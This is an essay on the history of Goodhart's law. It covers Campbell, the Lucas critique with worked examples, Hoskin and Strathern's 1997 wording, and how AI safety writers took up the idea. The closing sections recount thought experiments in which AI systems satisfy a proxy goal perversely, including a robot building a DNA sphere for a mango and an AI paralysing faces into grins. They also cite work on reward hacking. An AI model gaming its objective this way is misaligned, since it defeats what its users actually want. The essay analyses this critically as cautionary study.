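The full law is in the 1976 paper, but that date is misleading because Campbell gave a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. The bibliography lists papers from a Dartmouth College seminar of September 1974 as being in "this volume", which suggests that he prepared the text for a collection from that seminar. It also dates one of his own articles "probably 1975" and lists the study by Seidman and Couzens as forthcoming, although a journal published it in spring 1974.

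Campbell therefore probably had most of the text, including the crime statistics that illustrate the law, before Goodhart spoke in July 1975. The sentence stating the law is harder to date, because he could have added it after the Hungarian talk. But he had certainly published his warning about indicators by 1969, so Rodamar is right that Campbell described the gaming of official figures before Goodhart did.

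The claim is weaker for what Goodhart observed. Campbell's corruption pressures come from people with a stake in the figure, but the companies that borrowed money to deposit it had no stake in the size of M3. The closest parallel in Campbell's early work is an example in *Reforms as Experiments*. The divorce rate shifted after Germany changed its divorce law in 1900, but Campbell saw no reason to think that marriages had become happier. The new law had made the divorce rate a less valid indicator of marital discord. As with M3 after the 1971 banking reform, a change in the rules had made a statistic less reliable without anyone gaming it, but Campbell drew no general law from this.

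Nothing suggests that either man borrowed from the other. Campbell's bibliography does not include Goodhart, and they worked in different fields. *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, a web note, attributes the timing to governments having by then used numbers to guide policy for decades, long enough for the failures to show. The note includes the caveat that, in hindsight, the conditions for any simultaneous discovery can be called ripe.

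### Ridgway, Ravetz and Kerr

Before Campbell, V. F. Ridgway wrote about the harmful side effects of performance measurement in a 1956 article, which Campbell cites (as "Ridgeway") for further examples. Ridgway found problems with single measures, sets of several measures and composite scores. Campbell hoped that using several imperfect indicators would help, but acknowledged that Ridgway doubted it. Of Campbell's predecessors, Ridgway has the best claim to have described the gaming of performance measures, though he did not turn it into a rule that the damage grows with use.

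Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, discussed the problem in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971). He argued that when the goals of a task are complex or subtle, skilled people can pursue their own ends at the expense of the task. This explains why gaming is possible, including when someone has reduced the goal to a measure. But Ravetz was writing about tasks in general and did not state a law about indicators.

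The management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" in December 1975, a few months after the Sydney conference. He collected examples from organisations, such as universities that want good teaching but promote people for research. In Kerr's cases, the organisations reward the wrong thing from the start. He did not make the claim common to Campbell's law and the 1997 sentence, that a good measure goes bad because people use it.

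### How the argument reached AI safety

Manheim and Garrabrant raised the question of priority in AI safety writing before Rodamar's article came out, in a footnote from March 2018. They also observed there that people had stretched Goodhart's law so far that the term might have become ambiguous. They kept Goodhart's name in their title but named one of their categories after Campbell's law.

Manheim took a firmer position in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), a paper on how to design measures that are harder to game. The 2018 abstract says that Campbell and Goodhart noted the problem "independently". In a revision dated 23 January 2020, Manheim changed this to "independently by first Campbell, then Goodhart". The paper is mainly about organisations, but Manheim credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, with prompting his work on the subject.

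The new wording restates a view already in the 2018 version, whose main text says that Campbell "seems to have discovered the concept first" and cites a 2017 manuscript by Rodamar. The 2020 version keeps that statement, and Manheim added the order of discovery to the abstract, where more people would see it.

His bibliography, however, makes Goodhart appear to have been four years ahead, because it lists Goodhart's paper under 1975 and Campbell's under 1979, the year a journal reprinted it (Campbell 1979).

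Manheim also writes that Campbell was looking at how people exploit the measures used to judge them, while Goodhart had noticed that inferences about a system break down when the rules change. He describes Goodhart's observation as a precursor to the Lucas critique. On this reading, Campbell was first only in describing how people exploit measures.

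## The Lucas critique of 1976

The Lucas critique came before Goodhart's law. Lucas presented it at a conference in 1973, two years before Goodhart's joke in Sydney, but his paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976), came out three years after the conference. The trade publication Central Banking must be going by publication dates when it says that Goodhart's law "appears to pre-date the Lucas critique". Even by publication date, that claim is doubtful, since Lucas notes that he and the economist Thomas Sargent had already drawn the same conclusion about inflation in articles from 1972 and 1971 respectively.

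Lucas was writing about econometric models, large systems of equations that economists fit to past data. Economists used them to forecast the next few quarters and to compare what different policies would do. Lucas thought the forecasts were good and would get better, but he argued that simulations of alternative policies could "in principle, provide no useful information" about the real effects of those policies. Better estimates would not help, because his argument applied even to an equation that described the economy perfectly under the old policy.

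### Parameters that depend on the policy

The standard method, in Lucas's notation, starts from this equation:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the state of the economy in period *t*, such as output and prices. *x*ₜ stands for outside influences, including policies such as tax rates, and *ε*ₜ for random shocks. *F* is the form of the equations, and *θ* is a list of fixed parameters, such as the share of extra income that people spend. The economist estimates *θ* from past data, puts a different series of *x* into the equations for each policy, and compares the results. The comparison is valid only if *θ* stays the same whichever policy the government chooses.

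Lucas saw no reason why it should. The parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, and what they expect depends on the policy. He therefore proposed two equations:

*x*ₜ = *G*(*y*ₜ, *λ*, *η*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*(*λ*), *ε*ₜ)

*G* is the rule by which the authorities respond to the economy, *λ* is the list of numbers that define the rule, and *η*ₜ stands for random departures from it. A change of policy is a change in *λ*, which alters both *x* and *θ*. The standard method accounts only for the change in *x*.

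Lucas found signs in forecasters' habits that *θ* was moving. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should always improve an estimate of a fixed parameter. They re-estimated their equations often. After a run of errors in one direction, they adjusted an equation's constant to compensate. These habits explain how a model can forecast the next quarter well and still be useless for comparing policies over ten years. They are weaker evidence that policy moved the parameters, and Lucas accepted that some of the drift had other causes, such as new technology.

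Lucas used the investment tax credit to show how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated in 1967 how tax changes affect firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms regard every change as permanent. But a government that uses a tax credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they hurry to buy. Lucas assumed a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation. If the credit alternated between on and off each year, switching it on would raise the amount of capital firms wanted about seven times as much as a permanent credit would. If it was typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures come from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a somewhat smaller ratio with realistic delays.

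### The disappearing gain from inflation

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. The econometric models implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own product at once but have to guess the general level of prices. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for that one product, and produces more. A rise that everybody expected has no such effect. A simple version, with invented numbers, is:

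*y* = 0.5(*π* − *π*ᵉ)

Here *y* is output, as a percentage above or below normal, *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expect. Suppose inflation has fluctuated around 2% for years and people expect 2%. The equation then becomes *y* = 0.5*π* − 1. An economist who knows nothing about expectations can fit this line to the data perfectly.

The government now asks what would happen at 6% inflation. The line gives 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, a gain of 2% in output. But once people expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, and the line has become *y* = 0.5*π* − 3.

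| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output according to the old line | Actual output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| 2% | 3% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 6% | +2% | +2% |
| 6% | 6% | +2% | 0% |
| 6% | 7% | +2.5% | +0.5% |

In the third row the old line is still right, because the higher inflation surprised people. Lucas thought something similar had just happened in the real economy. The estimated Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of his day, but not the curve's subsequent shift.

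The slope of 0.5 can change too. In Lucas's model it equals *β* × *τ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²). Here *β* is how strongly sellers respond to what they think is a better price for their own product, *τ*² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and *σ*² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If *β* is 1 and the variances are equal, the slope is 0.5. If erratic policy triples *σ*², the slope falls to 0.25, because sellers have learned to attribute most price rises to general inflation.

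The economist David Glasner objects that Lucas built this model to give the answer he wanted. Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, points out that the model contains only one good and that the only thing that can go wrong in it is sellers misjudging the general price level. Sellers who earn more would presumably spend more and so raise output elsewhere, but Lucas leaves this out. Glasner likens the argument to drawing an equilateral triangle and concluding that all triangles have equal sides.

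This is a good objection to the claim that lasting inflation never raises output. It is weaker against the critique, because one plausible case in which *θ* changes is enough to show that economists can't assume it will stay constant. But Lucas also concluded that "any change in policy" will systematically alter the structure of these models, and he needed more than examples to show that.

### How the critique differs from the 1975 sentence

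Unlike the regularity in the 1975 sentence, which collapses, the one in the worked example survives the change of policy. Inflation and output still rise and fall together, and a newly arrived economist could fit another perfect line with the same slope. But the old line no longer works as a guide to choosing a policy. Lucas thought his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

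The causes differ as well. Goodhart blamed pressure "for control purposes" without giving a mechanism. Lucas described a mechanism that a change in policy triggers, whether or not anyone was using the equation for control. If a central bank had always used a regularity to set policy in the same way, the estimated parameters would already reflect this, and by Lucas's argument the bank could safely continue.

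The breakdown of the M3 equation fits Lucas's formula, because a supposedly constant part of the equation shifted after the 1971 reform changed the rules. It fits his explanation less well, because the companies that borrowed in order to deposit were responding to current interest rates, and their behaviour would make sense even if they had no view about future policy.

Lucas was also more hopeful that some things stay stable when policy changes. The 1975 sentence covers "any" observed regularity without distinguishing those that might last, whereas Lucas expected people's tastes and the available technology to be fairly stable. Economists now call such things "deep" parameters, though Lucas doesn't use the phrase in the paper. In the worked example, the equation with *π*ᵉ holds before and after the change, and only the fitted line fails. An economist who knows that equation can therefore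 predict the effect of a new policy if people's expectations under it are predictable.

Lucas thought people's responses to a policy could be forecast if the government announced a rule and people understood it. If the government improvised, people would learn the policy slowly and unevenly, and nobody could forecast their response. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict what citizens will do "must take the latter into their confidence". This is why Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, although he suspects that Goodhart exaggerated for effect.

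Economists dispute whether Lucas's solution works. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon had shown that Lucas and Sargent's method was vulnerable to Lucas's own argument. Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' choices too. That seems reasonable, since governments have reasons for changing their rules and people can try to anticipate the changes.

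### Is Goodhart's law the more general?

In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart describes the core of the Lucas critique as the idea that a new control mechanism changes the behaviour of the people it controls, who then usually have an incentive to meet the target. He thinks his law adds the authorities' wish to claim success. They may change their own behaviour, or do nothing when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

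He is right that Lucas left this out. The authorities in Lucas's model follow a rule, with some random error, and never manipulate the figures. But the incentive to meet a target is Goodhart's own addition, since nobody in Lucas's examples is trying to meet one. The sellers want to know whether their product has become more valuable, and the firms want to know when to buy equipment.

Lucas's argument is wider in another respect, because a tax change can upset an equation that no government has used for control. Each idea therefore covers cases that the other doesn't. In *Two versions of Goodhart's Law*, the economics blogger Noah Smith rightly rejects the common description of the law as a generalisation of the critique (Smith, 2013).

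### Milton Friedman's thermostat

Smith goes further and calls the 1975 sentence "obviously false". His counterexample is hand-washing. Populations that washed their hands more had less infectious disease, and the correlation held after governments promoted hand-washing. This shows that some regularities hold even when governments base policy on them, which is consistent with the sentence's claim that they "will tend to" collapse.

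Smith does accept another version of the law, in which financial assets become unreliable as indicators of economic trends once the government tries to regulate them. He points out that this can happen without any change in people's expectations, as long as the policy works. Similarly, the temperature of an unheated room gives a fair idea of the weather outside, but it gives none once a thermostat keeps the room at 20°C.

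Smith had in mind a suggestion by Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the Federal Reserve set policy by the inflation forecasts implicit in market prices. Smith objected that those prices would then mostly reflect traders' guesses about the Federal Reserve's next decision, which the Federal Reserve knows more about than traders do.

The thermostat is Milton Friedman's. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, wrote that American inflation before the mid-1980s looked like the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and afterwards like that of a room with a reasonably good one. He explained the improvement with an identity, *MV* = *Py*. *M* is the quantity of money, *V* its velocity (how often people spend it in a year), *P* the price level and *y* output. In growth rates, this is approximately:

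inflation = money growth + velocity growth − output growth

Suppose output grows by 3% a year and the central bank wants 2% inflation. The bank must hold money growth to 3% if velocity rises by 2%, but let money grow by 7% if velocity falls by 2%. Inflation is 2% either way, so anyone who compares only money and inflation will conclude that money has no effect on prices.

Friedman's figures for the United States look much like this. The Federal Reserve kept money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, and raised it to 7.5% when velocity fell. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout. Friedman used the comparison to praise the Federal Reserve and did not discuss the missing correlation.

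A later passage in The American Prospect replaces the thermostat with a driver who presses the accelerator uphill and eases off downhill. If the driver does this well, the car's speed doesn't correlate with either the pedal or the hills. Adding the hills to the equation doesn't solve the problem, because the pedal always moves with the hill and the data include no cases of a different pedal position on the same slope.

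This is a possible reading of the 1975 sentence, since the driver puts pressure on a regularity for control purposes and the regularity vanishes. It is almost the reverse of Lucas's argument, because the accelerator works exactly as before and only the correlation has gone, whereas in the inflation example the correlation remained but the promised gain had gone. This reading is also compatible with the thermostat example in *goodhart as epistemologist*, where the thermometer reading still tracks the room's temperature and only the fuel burned stops tracking it.

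The thermostat analogy doesn't explain what Goodhart saw, though. It requires a controller who succeeds, and M3 had grown far more than the Bank of England had forecast.

### Lucas's forerunners

Lucas claimed little originality. He wrote that almost everything in his paper was already implicit in Friedman, in John Muth's work on expectations and in a 1921 book by Frank Knight. He added that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, two founders of the tradition he was attacking, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Other economists trace the argument to the Norwegians Ragnar Frisch, in a 1938 article, and Trygve Haavelmo, in a long 1944 paper, neither of whom Lucas cites. The specific point about inflation came from Friedman and Edmund Phelps in the late 1960s. Glasner credits Lucas with restating it as a case of a general principle, and with explaining that principle so powerfully that it was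 named after him.

There is no sign that Lucas and Goodhart influenced each other. Lucas doesn't cite Goodhart, whose law didn't yet exist in 1973. Goodhart could have read Lucas's paper before he went to Sydney, but when he compares the two ideas in *Goodhart's law*, he doesn't say when he first came across the paper. His remark about past policy aims, which Steele quotes, comes close to Lucas's argument, but without a date it can't show whether Lucas influenced him.

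## How Hoskin and Strathern reworded the law, 1996 to 1997

For its first twenty years, Goodhart's law was mainly about money. The version about measures and targets came from a history of examinations, a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin. He opened the chapter by stating the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He wrote that people were coming to recognise it as "one of the overriding laws of our times".

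Hoskin called the chapter "The 'awful idea of accountability'", after a phrase from around 1800, when "awful" could still mean awe-inspiring. He argued that the law seems so inescapable because it follows from accountability, which he considered a modern invention. In his account, an organisation that holds people accountable gives them duties and sets in advance the standards and targets by which it will judge their performance. If that is right, organisations measure performance largely to set targets for it, and the law applies wherever people are accountable in this sense.

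Hoskin had been linking accounting with exams for at least ten years. In *Accounting and the Examination*, Hoskin and Macve (1986) borrowed the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of "power-knowledge", roughly the idea that methods of finding out about people are also methods of controlling them. They claimed that medieval universities developed such methods in their examinations, and that late-medieval advances in accounting grew out of them. They used the same history to explain why accountancy became nearly universal only in the nineteenth century. With this background, Hoskin could easily have seen a central banker's joke about control as a truth about exam marks.

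Hoskin wrote as if his readers had already heard of the law, so his wording may be older than his chapter.

### Strathern's lecture and article

In 1997 Marilyn Strathern gave the Founders' Memorial Lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, where she had studied and was a fellow. Girton College (2022) lists the lecture's title as "From Improvement to Enhancement: An Anthropological Comment on the Audit Culture". She adapted the lecture into *Improving ratings*, which the journal *European Review* published the same year. The article's first two references are works on the history of women at Cambridge, which suited an audience at Girton, a college founded for women.

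Strathern's subject was the "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. British universities faced more and more national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. She argued that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". This is close to the second of Campbell's two claims, that judging people by an indicator damages their work, though her fifteen references don't include Campbell. The article therefore covers both claims, while its famous sentence covers only the first.

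Relying on Hoskin, Strathern wrote that higher education had helped to invent these practices, so universities were not simply victims of them. A blog post, *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, quotes her account of a 1792 proposal to mark all exam answers numerically, so that examiners could declare the best candidate "Number One". Written marks also left a permanent record for later inspection. Strathern argued that once people could measure human performance, they could set targets for it.

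Strathern's 1997 sentence was part of this discussion, and she followed it immediately with an example about degree classes. An upper second, or "2.1", is the second-highest of the four classes that British universities award. She wrote that the more a 2.1 "becomes an expectation", the poorer it becomes as "a discriminator of individual performances".

Here is what that could mean for an employer who compares two graduates picked at random, with invented figures:

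| Degree class | Share of graduates before | Share once a 2.1 is the expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | 15% |
| 2.1 | 40% | 75% |
| 2.2 | 30% | 8% |
| Third | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that the two have different classes | 70% | 41% |

(The last row is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. In the first column, that is 1 − (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.70.)

This can happen without anyone cheating. Examiners may have become more lenient, or students may have worked harder and deserved their 2.1s. If students did work harder, the class still accurately reflects the standard they reached, but an employer learns less from it about how they differ. So in Strathern's own example, a "good measure" is one that can be used to tell people apart, a narrower meaning than most people who quote her have in mind. The example, like Campbell's law, also describes a matter of degree ("the more",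 "the poorer"), whereas the sentence before it is all or nothing.

Strathern then says that Hoskin describes this as Goodhart's law, after Goodhart's observation that instruments of monetary control lead people to invent other devices for monetary flexibility. She lists no work by Goodhart in her references, so she probably knew the law through Hoskin. Her summary fits the wrong episode, the later 1970s, when British banks found new channels for credit to get round the corset. The companies that inflated M3 in 1972–73 used ordinary overdrafts and deposits.

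Goodhart had mentioned his law only to set it aside, and Strathern also moved on quickly from her version. In her next sentence, which begins with "However", she wrote that targets that seem measurable become "enticing tools for improvement". She was more interested in why institutions keep setting such targets. Again drawing on Hoskin, she explained this partly by saying that people confuse "is" with "ought". For example, a mark of 62 records what a student has done, but people also take it to mean that the student ought to get 65 next time.

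### How much of the wording is Strathern's

The two versions are very close:

- Hoskin, 1996: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure"
- Strathern, 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"

Hoskin's version already contains the idea and the phrase "becomes a target". Strathern rewrote the beginning and the end. Her "When a measure" is a little less absolute than Hoskin's "every measure". Her ending is also weaker than "becomes a bad measure", since a measure can stop being good without becoming bad. In the earlier example, the exam was no longer a good measure after the coaching, but a ministry would still have done better using the scores than guessing. Unlike Hoskin's ending, Strathern's also implies that the measure was good to begin with.

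The sentence is therefore hers and most of its content is Hoskin's. She did not hide this, since she named him immediately afterwards. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, credit it in the fairest way, to Strathern "following Hoskin", with the page number, 308. (They are less careful with Goodhart. They give a page for the 1975 sentence too, but in their version a regularity "will start to collapse", where Goodhart had "tend to".)

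Even Strathern's ending may not be original. The Union of International Associations, a research body in Brussels, maintains an online encyclopedia of world problems. One entry, *Distortion of indicators of achievement*, gives Goodhart's law as the claim that anything that is a target, plan or objective "ceases to be a good measure". Those are Strathern's words, and Hoskin's version doesn't contain them. The encyclopedia had printed editions before 1997, and the entry's examples from Soviet planning suggest that at least some of the text is old. But the only date on the entry is its last update, in December 2024, and an editor could have added the line after reading Strathern. An edition from before 1997 that contained the line would show that Strathern wasn't the first to use those words.

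### From a regularity to a measure

Between them, Hoskin and Strathern replaced nearly every important word of the 1975 sentence.

| 1975 sentence | 1997 sentence | What the change adds | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Any observed statistical regularity" | "a measure" | Marks, ratings and rankings that nobody has compared with anything else | The second variable, and the reminder that the evidence comes from past data |
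| "pressure … for control purposes" | "becomes a target" | A person or institution expected to reach a certain figure | Control without a target, such as the Bank of England's before 1976 |
| "will tend to collapse" | "ceases to be a good measure" | A judgment of how useful the measure is | The hedge, and a result that a statistician can check |

The change in the first row matters most. An economist can test the 1975 sentence by estimating the link between two variables before and after the pressure begins. To test the 1997 sentence, one first has to decide what the measure is supposed to measure, and people with different goals in mind can get opposite results. M3, for instance, remained a good measure of how much money people and firms held in cash and bank deposits, but its relationship with incomes and interest rates broke down. The coached pupils' scores were still a good guide to how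 well they could handle that exam, though a poor guide to their knowledge.

In 1972–73 the relationship failed because the Bank of England had changed the rules for banks. The shorter wording also makes it natural to blame such a failure on the measure or the people it measures, though neither was at fault in that case.

By writing about targets, Hoskin and Strathern brought motives into the law. A university with a target for its ratings has a strong interest in those ratings, unlike the companies that inflated M3. They moved the law away from what Goodhart had observed and towards Campbell's subject. Their version applies to far more of modern life, but it is much less original, because Campbell had already made a similar point about test scores.

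Hood and Piotrowska, writing later on public administration, went further and summarised Goodhart's law as a prediction that important administrative numbers "tend to be gamed out of meaningfulness". They acknowledge that Goodhart did not use the word "gaming" when he formulated the law, and they date its common use in their field to the early 2000s.

Hood and Piotrowska's work on British public spending also shows a problem with the word "ceases". They compare what a department actually spends with what it reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that it spends £100 million a year on a service, and ministers then promise to protect that spending. If officials relabel £8 million of other costs as part of the service, reported spending rises by 8% but the service gets no more money. The figures from before and after the promise are no longer comparable, which fits the 1997 sentence. But a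 government can also create a spending category with the incentive built in. Officials then have a reason to misreport from the first day, so the figure may never have been a good measure, in which case it can't cease to be one. Hood and Piotrowska argue that Goodhart's law can still apply here if the incentive later gets stronger. That fits the 1975 sentence better, because it refers to pressure, which can increase, while the 1997 sentence depends only on whether a measure is a target.

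### How the sentence lost its author

Goodhart's law was known outside economics before Hoskin wrote about it, though still as a law about finance. McIntyre cites a definition from the 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a one-volume British reference book. This definition is about regulating financial assets, and is the version Noah Smith accepts. The explanation in *Pears* is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. Strathern's summary of what Goodhart had noticed is much like this.

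McIntyre put Strathern's sentence on the web, on a page of the Cambridge mathematics department's website written in 2000 and last updated in October 2001. He listed three versions of the law: the one from *Pears*, Goodhart's own statement from his 1984 book, and Strathern's. He credited the sentence to Strathern, said that she was following Hoskin, and gave full references for both. But the page was about Goodhart's law, and Strathern's version was the one people would find easiest to remember and copy.

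Wikipedia's article on the law begins by saying that it "has been stated as" the 1997 sentence, and names Strathern only in a footnote and a later passage. The introduction to its article on Goodhart has said that he is best known for formulating a law "which states" the 1997 sentence. This misquotes him, as some AI papers also do. The article correctly attributes the wording to Strathern further down, but anyone who reads only the introduction will think it is Goodhart's.

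Hoskin's role has been forgotten more thoroughly than Strathern's. The post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes Strathern's passage about the 2.1 but cuts the sentence in which she credits Hoskin. Its readers see her words under the name of Goodhart's law, without her explanation of how the two became connected.

Goodhart seems to have learned of Hoskin's chapter from Wikipedia. In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he writes that "as noted in Wikipedia" Hoskin had illustrated the law's "broader applicability". McIntyre had earlier written online that Hoskin's article "illustrates the wide applicability" of the law. The phrases are so similar that Goodhart's probably came from McIntyre's by way of Wikipedia.

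### The "information content" version

In a third common version, an indicator loses its "information content" when somebody makes it a target. The *Goodhart's law* entry on the LessWrong forum's old wiki says that an indicator of success in social or economic policy, once made a target, "will lose the information content that would qualify it to play such a role".

One simple measure of information content is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one thing that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. In the school example, exam scores accounted for about 77% of the variation in pupils' knowledge before the coaching (0.88²) and 16% afterwards (0.40²). The scores lost most, but not all, of their information. This fits the wiki's wording, which implies only that too little information remains for the indicator to serve its purpose.

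The wiki's version combines parts of the other two. It uses Strathern's word "target" but, like Goodhart's remark, applies only to policy. By referring to information, it also restores some of what the word "measure" left out, since information has to be about something.

The economist John Kay makes that second variable explicit in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*. He credits Goodhart with the idea that once policymakers turn a measure into a target, it no longer has "the information content that appeared to make it relevant". He explains that people change their behaviour to meet the target, which alters the relationship between the target and the policymaker's real objective. For the money supply, that objective was the availability of credit, and for measures of a bank's risk, it is the danger the bank is actually in.

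Kay was writing about the Basel rules, international standards that require banks to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. To take an invented example, suppose the rules count some loans at 100% of their value and another asset at 20%. A bank that replaces £100 million of the loans with the same amount of the other asset cuts its measured risk from £100 million to £20 million. If the new asset is really half as risky as the loans, measured risk has fallen by 80% but true risk by only 50%, and a regulator who relies on the measure will think the bank is safer than it is. Kay thought that banks responding to the rules in this way probably explained a finding by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that more complex rules worked worse.

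Kay's wording is a reasonable paraphrase of Goodhart's idea, but the phrase "information content" doesn't seem to be Goodhart's. It doesn't appear in his 1975 sentence, his 1997 rewording or his encyclopedia entry. People who copied the wording have credited it to Wikipedia, and it most likely came from an earlier version of Wikipedia's article on the law. Whoever wrote it may have been an economist, since economists often discuss the information content of an indicator.

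## How AI safety writers took up the law, to 2016

Goodhart's law entered AI safety writing in its "information content" version. The LessWrong user blogospheroid gave that version in a 13 March 2010 post, *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, and named Wikipedia as the source.

Blogospheroid's post seems to be the forum's first about the law by name. LessWrong's list of posts under its entry *Goodhart's law* includes only one older item, "Markets are Anti-Inductive", from February 2009. In it Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that patterns in market prices tend to vanish once traders exploit them. That is close to the 1975 sentence, but an editor could have filed the post under the law years later. An older use of the name may turn up in a comment or on a mailing list. The name spread quickly after blogospheroid's post,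 which six posts and comments had linked to by the end of March and more than twenty by the end of the year.

### AI as a remedy

Blogospheroid was writing mainly about governments and companies, where superiors want something they can't define, *G*, and so set a simpler target, *G*\*, that has so far correlated with *G*. Most subordinates pursue *G*\* by whatever means they can find. Those who care only about *G*\* get ahead of colleagues who try to serve both, and the correlation between *G* and *G*\* weakens until it disappears. This competition between subordinates adds to what Goodhart and Strathern had written, because it explains how a proxy can keep getting worse even if most people start out honest.

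The main example was the Soviet nail factories, which Campbell had also used. One reader rightly doubted that the correlation between *G* and *G*\* has to fall in such a case. Suppose two factories make 100 and 200 ordinary nails, worth one rouble each. When given a target for the number of nails, they switch to making 1,000 and 2,000 tiny ones, worth 0.05 roubles each. The second factory still produces twice as many nails and twice as much value as the first, so the correlation across factories is intact, but the value of each factory's output has halved. In Lucas's inflation example, too, the relationship holds without producing the promised gain.

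The post mentions AI only as a possible solution. Blogospheroid's favourite was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. The reasoning was that nobody would need a *G*\* if *G* were fully defined. A commenter replied that until somebody designed it properly, the proposal was a black box that everyone agreed was good.

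Blogospheroid also called the Lucas critique "a relatively specific formulation" of Goodhart's law. This is the same mistake that Noah Smith later objected to.

Two months later, in a post of 10 May 2010, another user, Alexandros, asked whether Google was "paperclipping" the web. The word refers to a thought experiment about an AI that converts everything into paperclips because its makers told it to produce them. Google wanted to find good pages and used links from other pages as a proxy for quality, so website owners manufactured links. Alexandros called this "optimization by proxy" and considered it a small, real example of the danger from an AI with a badly chosen goal.

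Alexandros had worked on the idea for at least a year and a half without calling it Goodhart's law. In a follow-up of 27 May, *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, Alexandros explains that commenters had pointed out blogospheroid's post. The follow-up also describes a kind of proxy that might survive any amount of pressure because it is too hard to fake without having the real thing. Cryptography provides an example. If a document can be decrypted with someone's public key, this shows that the owner of the matching private key produced it, however much a forger wants to imitate it. Unless someone steals the key or the method has a flaw, this is a good counterexample to the 1997 sentence.

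### A mango made of DNA

*Goodhart's Law and Genies* applies the law to powerful AI much more directly, and quotes the 1975 sentence. A note at the top reads "Written in 2010. Possibly of historic interest only", so its author evidently posted it later. It can't have introduced the forum's readers to the law, but it is evidence of what people were discussing in 2010 (the author thanks Anna Salamon, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute).

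The essay starts by objecting to the word "any" in the 1975 sentence. People use the regularity between eating and feeling less hungry to control their hunger, and it hasn't collapsed. Whether a regularity survives depends on what causes it. If *A* and *B* go together, *A* may cause *B*, *B* may cause *A*, or something else may cause both. Changing *A* can change *B* only in the first case.

The author then imagines asking an extremely capable robot for a mango. The robot has learned what a mango is from examples. Every mango so far has been less than a metre across and contained at least a million strands of mango DNA, and nothing else has met both conditions. The robot therefore delivers a small yellow sphere full of mango DNA.

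More examples of ordinary fruit would not correct the robot, because its rule already classifies all of them correctly. A preference for simple rules would not help either, because the robot's rule is already simple and human concepts are complicated. The robot's concept and the human one match on everything that occurs naturally, but that is a tiny part of what the robot could build. If it picks an object that fits its rule by some standard of its own, such as which is easiest to make, the object will almost certainly not be a mango.

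This is a good argument, but it is quite different from Goodhart's. The rule was always wrong about yellow spheres of DNA, but the error did not show because no such spheres existed. Nobody reacts to being measured, and no institution changes.

One remedy the author suggested was to have the robot copy the least powerful machine that could do the job, which would fetch a mango from the kitchen instead of assembling one from atoms. Another was to have the robot consult a simulated human brain about what counts as a mango. The author preferred this second kind of remedy, because people want powerful machines partly to make new things.

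### The worry before the name

The fear that a machine will do what people tell it to do instead of what they want is older than Goodhart's law. In 1960, fifteen years before the Sydney conference, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

Yudkowsky made the point in two essays without relying on Goodhart's law. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), a user asks a wish-granting device to get their trapped mother far from the centre of a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. In the second essay, from 2008, he suggested that a machine that had learned to value smiles from pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

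The philosopher Nick Bostrom did not either. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave such failures their best-known name, "perverse instantiation", which he used for cases where an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his example, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses human facial muscles into permanent grins. If they forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

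In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019), Gordon Seidoh Worley remembers learning the point "on mailing lists of yore", from arguments that were more intuitive and less formal than later ones. Later writers named this worry after Goodhart. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, reports that people often use "Goodhart's Law" for the observation that optimising proxies tends to lead to "perverse instantiations", and that they attribute the observation to Goodhart's 1975 paper.

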